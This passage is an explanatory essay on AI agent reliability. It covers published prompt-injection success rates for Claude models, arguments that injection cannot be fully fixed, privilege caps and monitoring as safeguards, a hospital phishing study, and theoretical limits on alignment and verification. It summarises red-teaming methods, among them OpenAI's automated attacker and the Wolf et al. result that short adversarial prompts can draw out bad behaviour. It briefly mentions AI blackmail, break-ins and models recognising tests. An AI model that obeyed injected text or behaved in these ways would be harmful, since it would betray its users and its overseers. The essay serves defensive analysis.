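Real attempts are not independent, however. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single very strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. This is likely because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts and further attempts rarely succeed against the rest.

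So a developer who extrapolates from a single attempt may overestimate the danger. The developer can also underestimate it, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Success rates that developers publish

The table shows results for Anthropic's models, for which unusually detailed figures are available. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 and the Opus 4.8 browser agent from the models' system cards. The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and all the results for Opus 5 are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The safeguards are extra protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

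| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), coding | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| The same, with safeguards | | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026), browser | 31.5% | |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026), Gray Swan's general test | | 2.0% after 15 |
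| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | |

How well an agent resists attacks depends at least as much on the kind of work as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. A company that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the model through a graphical interface.

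The table ends in July 2026. Anthropic has since published prompt injection results in the system cards for newer models, and its summaries point to further progress. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 throughout. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for this kind of attack. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work. This matters because companies give much of their routine reading to cheap models.

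Opus 5's zero is impressive but is a smaller improvement than it looks, because Opus 4.8's browser agent had already come down to 0.5 per cent with safeguards on, and to zero in all 129 scenarios when it did not reason before acting. By the rule of three, a clean result in 129 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3 per cent of similar ones. Even that limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, whereas an attacker will search for the ones where the agent is weak.

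The Gray Swan result is more informative about persistence. If attempts were independent, a 2.0 per cent success rate after 15 attempts would imply about 0.13 per cent per attempt and about 13 per cent after 100 attempts. If some situations are easier to exploit than others, as they were for Opus 4.5, the 100-attempt figure would be lower, unless the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

Developers are hard to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports tests of only one route of attack, the model's connections to other services, and only of attacks that OpenAI already knew about. A developer is most likely to have defended against the attacks it knows about.

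### Is the weakness structural?

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection.

His argument starts from an older attack on databases. Websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. In the 1990s, attackers found that they could type text into a web form and the database would carry it out as a command. Developers eventually fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains.

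Language models do not separate instructions from other text. A developer's instructions and a stranger's e-mail reach the model as one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark the outside text or train the model to give it less weight, but David C considers these measures an attempt to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Filters that block suspicious phrases are weaker still, because an order can be rephrased in endless ways. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with powers that a less privileged outsider can trick it into using.

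OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, for a different reason. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams, which persist because the people behind them keep adapting. After Opus 5 came out, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly argued that people will always find vulnerabilities and others will exploit them.

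Neither argument sets a minimum failure rate. David C shows why a model cannot offer the guarantee that a well-built database can, and he hedges even that, writing of "a good chance" that no complete fix will come. Employees also lack a built-in barrier between information and orders. A clerk who opens a letter demanding payment has to judge whether it deserves obedience, and most clerks usually judge correctly. A learned distinction can therefore work well most of the time. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came after both statements, and it doesn't contradict them, because 2 per cent is not zero. (Some researchers have tried to prove that a determined opponent can always bring out unwanted behaviour, which would be a stronger claim.)

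OpenAI, meanwhile, tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to look for them. The model could test each attack on a simulation of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. It found strategies that human testers had missed, some of which led the agent through harmful tasks of a hundred steps or more. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these strategies and gave the new version to all Atlas users. This makes successful attacks harder to find, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

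### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The best reply to the structural argument is that a company can tolerate a gullible agent if the agent can't do much harm. David C recommends that designers concentrate on restricting the agent's actions with ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement.

Suppose a customer service agent is allowed to pay refunds, and the payment system caps them at $1,000 a day for the whole company. Even if an attacker fools the agent every time, the company loses at most $1,000 a day in refunds. This limit is the same whatever the attacker's success rate, so nobody has to estimate that rate. The cap should cover all copies of the agent together. If 500 copies each had their own $1,000 cap, the same attack could cost $500,000 a day, since text that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

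David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of anyone whose text it reads. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers would then have no more power than a stranger. Microsoft's related design, FIDES, controls where information can flow inside an agent system. PYMNTS describes it as preventing this kind of attack deterministically, by a fixed rule instead of a probability.

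Such rules make agents much less useful. People want a browser agent because it can read a stranger's web page and then buy something with their account, which a strict version of the rule would forbid. OpenAI's milder advice to users is to keep the agent logged out of sites that the task doesn't need, give it narrow instructions, and read its confirmation requests carefully before approving a purchase or an e-mail. The last step relies on people checking work that is nearly always fine, which they do badly.

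Hard limits also can't protect the quality of the work. If an agent can only recommend job applicants for interview, an applicant who fools it gets no access to the company's files but may still get the interview.

### Phishing at a hospital

The human equivalent of prompt injection is phishing, in which an attacker's e-mail tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment on 19,789 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. About once a month, the hospital system sent each employee a fake phishing e-mail, and employees who clicked the link failed.

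In the first month, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked on the test e-mail. By the eighth month, 56 per cent had clicked at least once and about a quarter at least twice. One person clicked every time. Hundreds of employees who had passed seven tests failed the last.

The wording made an enormous difference:

| Subject of the e-mail | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Shared document (Microsoft) | 9.0% |
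| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

Across all the e-mails, staff clicked about 13 per cent of the time. If these clicks had been independent, about two-thirds of employees would have clicked at least once in eight e-mails, somewhat more than actually did. As with Opus 4.5, repeated attempts raised the chance of success more slowly than this calculation predicts, probably because some employees are harder to fool than others.

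Training barely helped. The hospital randomly assigned employees to see either one of four kinds of training page or, as a control, only an error message when they clicked. Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. Failure rates did not vary significantly with how recently staff had completed the compulsory annual course.

UC San Diego says that three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training material. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, but they may already have been more careful. Employees who completed several static lessons did worse with each additional lesson, perhaps because only people who keep clicking see the lessons repeatedly.

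The hospital's 13 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts come from tests too different to show that the model is harder to fool. The hospital used ready-made e-mails, and nobody refined them after each failure as an attacker might. It also let them past its mail filters, which would have stopped some real phishing e-mails. A click is a milder failure than obeying an attacker's order, because an employee who clicks a link may still become suspicious before typing a password.

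### What carries over from staff to agents

An organisation of this size can't rely on everyone to resist such e-mails. Even the least successful one, which fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, would have fooled about 360 people if all 19,789 had received it, and an attacker may need to fool only one. Employers therefore filter mail, limit what each account can open, require a second proof of identity at login, and ask a second person to approve large payments. When a supplier e-mails new bank details, a careful accounts department checks them by phoning a number it already has, not the one in the e-mail.

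Limits on access work for agents as they do for employees. Instead of making the phone call, an agent can check the request against records that the outsider could not have written. A second approval is less effective for agents if the approver is another copy of the model that has read the same e-mail.

Staff also protect each other when one of them recognises a fraud and warns the rest. Agents need a substitute for these warnings, and David C suggests detailed logs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed commands can expose them early. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, cutting an attacker off after ten attempts instead of 100 would have reduced the success rate from 63 to 33.6 per cent. Early detection works only if the failed attempts happen where the company can see them.

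Training probably works better on agents than on people. More than half of the hospital's training sessions lasted under ten seconds, whereas a developer can train a model on every attack it has found and deliver the result to every copy. But identical copies also share weaknesses, which is the main reason to keep an agent's powers narrow. At the hospital, 44 per cent of employees never clicked, and an employee who did put mainly their own account at risk. An attack that works on an agent may work at every company that uses the same model, until the developer finds and fixes the weakness.

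## Whether the remaining failures can be proved unavoidable

Better training and stronger safeguards have cut many of these failure rates, but nobody has shown that any of them is zero. Some researchers argue that failures will always remain because reliability has a structural limit, a bound that better training of the same kind of system cannot remove.

Five such arguments are general enough to cover almost any task, and none of them sets a minimum failure rate above zero. Some apply to any agent, human or machine, and some only to models built and trained as they are now. Others limit what anyone can know about an agent's reliability, however reliable it is.

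| Argument | What it limits | Does it apply to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt will bring out any behaviour that training has only made rare | Present models | Not as it stands |
| No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is aligned | Any agent | Yes, if a computer could reproduce their thinking |
| Nobody can specify or test behaviour in situations that nobody foresees | What can be known | Yes, though people are more familiar |
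| No practical test can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours | What can be known | Yes |
| Each further nine costs too much | Present methods | Unclear |

### A prompt for every behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under several assumptions, that if a model has any tendency to behave badly, however slight, some prompt will bring it out.

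They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read a prompt. Alignment training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever it has just read. They also assume that its text stays recognisable, meaning that each further sentence the bad source writes is more likely to come from it than from the good source, by a factor that averages at least e^β.

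The proof works like a detective identifying an author. As the model reads a prompt s, the balance between the two sources shifts according to Bayes's rule:

odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If an attacker takes the prompt from the bad source, each sentence multiplies these odds by about e^β. The odds grow exponentially, and a small α only makes them start lower. The model's average score is sure to fall below γ + ε for some prompt of this many sentences:

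length = (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) / β

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. The table uses β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

| Weight of the bad source | Length of prompt, in sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.9 |
| 1 in a trillion | 6.3 |

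Each additional nine of reliability adds less than half a sentence to the prompt needed to make the model behave badly. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds 1.4 sentences. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. The ordinary chat version of Llama 2 began to behave badly after about three of these sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

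The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. Anyone can describe a model as a mixture of two sources, but the worse source might still behave well after some prompts, in which case the theorem may not apply. The mixture also treats the prompt and the answer as one text by one author, which suits a base model better than a chat model, which developers train to answer someone else's words.

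The theorem also doesn't cover a separate program that blocks bad output, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could help. More importantly, it gives no failure rate for ordinary use, because it doesn't estimate how often anyone will send such a prompt. The theorem does give reason to expect failures when a determined attacker is involved, as with prompt injection.

The algebra would also apply to a person whose conduct was this kind of mixture. But a clerk who reads three abusive sentences doesn't take them as evidence that they are abusive themselves. People can be persuaded to behave badly, but an attacker cannot try 1,000 arguments on copies of the same clerk and then use the most effective one on the original.

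A later limit, from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), is also conditional. It holds for every training method, but only for a given base model and a given measure of good behaviour, so a developer who reaches it can still change the base model.

### No procedure for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a harmful answer. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

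Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why. Suppose someone had a verifier that could read any program and report whether it was aligned. A programmer could then write a program that does the following:

1. It runs the verifier on its own code.
2. If the verdict is "aligned", it gives a harmful answer.
3. If the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves perfectly.

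Either verdict would be wrong, so no such verifier can exist. The proof that every model must sometimes invent facts uses the same method.

The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that answers every request with "no" will never reveal a password. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build AI from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training a model and trying to verify it afterwards.

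They describe two ways to get a guarantee for a model that always finishes its calculation. One is to check every possible input. This works in principle because the inputs have a fixed maximum length, but it would take far too long in practice. An input of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and checking a billion of them a second would take 40 trillion years.

The other is a filter, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. But somebody has to write a judge that detects every harmful output, and Melo and colleagues admit that this is the main difficulty. Agents are harder still, because they call the model repeatedly and may never stop, while the judge assesses one output at a time. Melo and colleagues would limit the number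 of steps, which would make it possible in principle to check whether an agent is aligned, though the agent could still fail that check.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a guarantee would not last. An AI that rewrites itself becomes a different program, and no procedure can decide in every case whether the next version will still be safe. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the rewriting, and a developer could avoid the problem in the same way as before, by accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety. As Gumbau Mezquita argues, such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or certainty, but a lasting guarantee would still be possible.

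*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further and concludes from undecidability that sufficiently powerful models will be irreducibly unpredictable. This doesn't follow for everyday use, because a program can behave predictably on every request people actually make even if no procedure could settle every question about it.

If a computer could reproduce human thinking, Rice's theorem would apply to people too, and no interview could correctly sort every possible applicant into honest and dishonest. Employers manage without such an interview because they only have to judge the people who actually apply.

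### Situations that nobody specified

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, makes a more practical argument. Byrnes researches AI safety and previously worked at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the component in those conditions beforehand, but it worked the first time. Byrnes describes how engineers achieve this:

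1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
2. They know which conditions it must withstand, such as heat, vibration and sabotage.
3. They understand it well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts.
4. They design tests that produce many measurements, and compare these with the calculations. A mismatch reveals something they had overlooked.

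Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as the most capable people, founding and running a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of, so they could not write the specification that the first step requires.

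Byrnes considers these methods the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in new conditions, but says that nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. He suspects that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives instead of its actions.

An obvious reply is to specify only what the AI must not do, and the law already contains a long list of prohibitions. Byrnes answers that a clever AI which obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and that if developers could make it obey the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough. He has a point that the list wouldn't need to be long, but a well-meaning agent can still learn from a list what its owners consider bad, as people do from laws.

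Others expect trial and error to work because AI improves gradually. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) also expects continuous progress, but thinks there will be no pause between AI becoming an expert scientist and companies using it for high-stakes work. Byrnes thinks even gradual progress would eventually bring a large distribution shift, from a test environment to a world with millions of very fast AIs that invent things and coordinate with each other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that developers cannot wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

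A reader suggested starting with narrower goals, such as making a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compares this to designing a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become 99.99 per cent reliable at a particular thing in a particular situation, but does not consider them robust. Claude's break-ins fit his description, because they happened in a situation that Anthropic had never tested.

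Two other suggestions from readers avoid part of the problem. One is to specify only the disasters and the circumstances that make them possible. For example, an engineer can protect a device from lightning by keeping it indoors during thunderstorms, without specifying anything else it does. The other is a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can make the switch very reliable without understanding the AI, although someone still has to notice in time that it's needed.

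Human founders have no complete specification either, and investors back them anyway. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations. But founders belong to a species with a long track record, work at human speed and can't make a million copies of themselves.

Byrnes's argument shows that good test results are a weak reason to expect an AI to succeed in new conditions unless developers also understand why it passed. It does not prove that the AI will fail there. How much understanding developers need is disputed. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog predicts that they can probably "muddle through" without deep understanding.

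### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers have faced a similar problem with software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that testing cannot establish the reliability that aviation demands.

Aviation's target of less than one failure per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the derivation assumes that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, or four per ten million flight hours. The aim was to bring this below one per ten million. The derivation also assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, so each could have only a hundredth of that limit, or one per billion hours.

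A system that fails once in a billion hours runs for 114,000 years on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 11 years. Butler and Finelli's example requires a failure rate ten times lower, so their times are ten times longer. A single failure also gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Redundancy seems to offer a short cut. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, the programs vote on every output, and each program is wrong once in a million runs. If p is the failure rate of one program and their errors are independent, then

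chance that at least two are wrong ≈ 3p² = 3 in a trillion

At one run per second, the voted system would fail about once in 93 million hours if its three programs failed independently, but about once in 280 hours if they always failed together. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

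Better evidence of independence would take too long to collect. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate over 300 times too low. Voting among copies of an AI model has the same weakness.

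Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it takes about 1.3 years of testing to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate over ten hours of operation. AI developers can also run many tests in parallel, so three billion trials may be feasible. But someone has to judge whether each result is right, and the results can still mislead if the tests are unrepresentative or the software changes.

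These limits concern evidence, so a system might already fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to show it by testing. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. The same limit applies to people, since no employer could test a pilot for a billion hours.

### What aviation does instead

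Aircraft manufacturers rely partly on arguments about design. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance document from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to ensure that no single failure prevents a safe flight and landing. They must also allow for a second failure on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable.

Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of its two hydraulic circuits, and each circuit fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both circuits will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can measure each circuit's failure rate, and physically separating the circuits gives them a reason to multiply the two rates. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for parts that wear out or break, but not for design mistakes, which separation does not prevent.

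Aviation mostly doesn't use failure rates to judge software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on models for predicting software reliability, because nobody could trust their results. Manufacturers instead have to show that they wrote, reviewed and tested the software carefully against its requirements. Passengers therefore already depend on software whose reliability nobody has measured to nine nines.

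Formal verification can provide stronger evidence by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input in a given range. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system with verification in mind. Engineers don't individually design a language model's billions of internal numbers, which are set during training.

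### Could proofs do the same for AI?

Formal verification works for small neural networks, but *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that existing tools can handle only networks far smaller than modern general-purpose models. Its solution is to attach a small module to a large model and verify only the module.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a weaker kind of guarantee, a mathematical bound on the probability of harmful output. The bound relies on a separate judge, either a person or another trained network, to decide what counts as harmful, so it doesn't cover kinds of harm that the judge overlooks.

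Agents also need a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A system can then provably obey a rule that nobody intended. Monitoring an agent's actions as it works is the most mature method and the only one that companies have demonstrably used in real products, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

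Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might eventually provide the understanding that Byrnes wants. Researchers can already find and suppress some of the internal signs that a model recognises a test. But a safety argument like aviation's would have to show that no dangerous mechanism exists, which is much harder than finding a single mechanism.

For now, the most convincing guarantees cover simple parts around the model, such as a cap on the refunds an agent can issue. Engineers cannot yet verify that the agent will treat customers fairly.

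### The price of each nine

Even if a lower failure rate is possible, reaching it might take too much work. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is only the first nine, and that every nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo in about 2014, but the company needed many more years to build a product. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

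Patel objected that driverless cars took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas newer AI models already have both. Karpathy was not sure how much of either these models have without further engineering, and pointed out that they still make many mistakes.

If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, nine nines would take only three times as much work as three. But his figures for Tesla are too vague to show whether that was true there. An engineer of large cloud systems, replying to Byrnes, reported that after about three nines, each further nine takes far more effort and requires giving up features and making changes more slowly.

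Butler and Finelli's data show how both could be right. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level on average, so each additional nine of reliability took between one and two repairs. That fits Karpathy's claim, as long as someone has already found the bug. But rarer bugs take longer to appear. The table extends the trend from the first six bugs to later ones, for a program that handles ten inputs a second.

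| Bug | How often it causes a failure | Average wait for it to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1 in 900 inputs | 1.5 minutes |
| 10th | 1 in 1.1 million | 31 hours |
| 15th | 1 in 1.3 billion | 4 years |
| 20th | 1 in 1.5 trillion | 4,900 years |

The wait grows exponentially even though the number of repairs grows steadily. Six bugs are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, and AI failures rarely have a single cause that a programmer can remove. Results from AI are mixed. Voting on the moves of a puzzle added nines of reliability easily, while Anthropic's training against blackmail seemed to add them more slowly.

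AI developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. OpenAI, for example, trains a model to attack its browser agent. A good search may find in a day failures that would take years to appear in ordinary use. The effort needed for each additional nine of reliability will therefore depend largely on how well such searches find failures that nobody has thought of yet.
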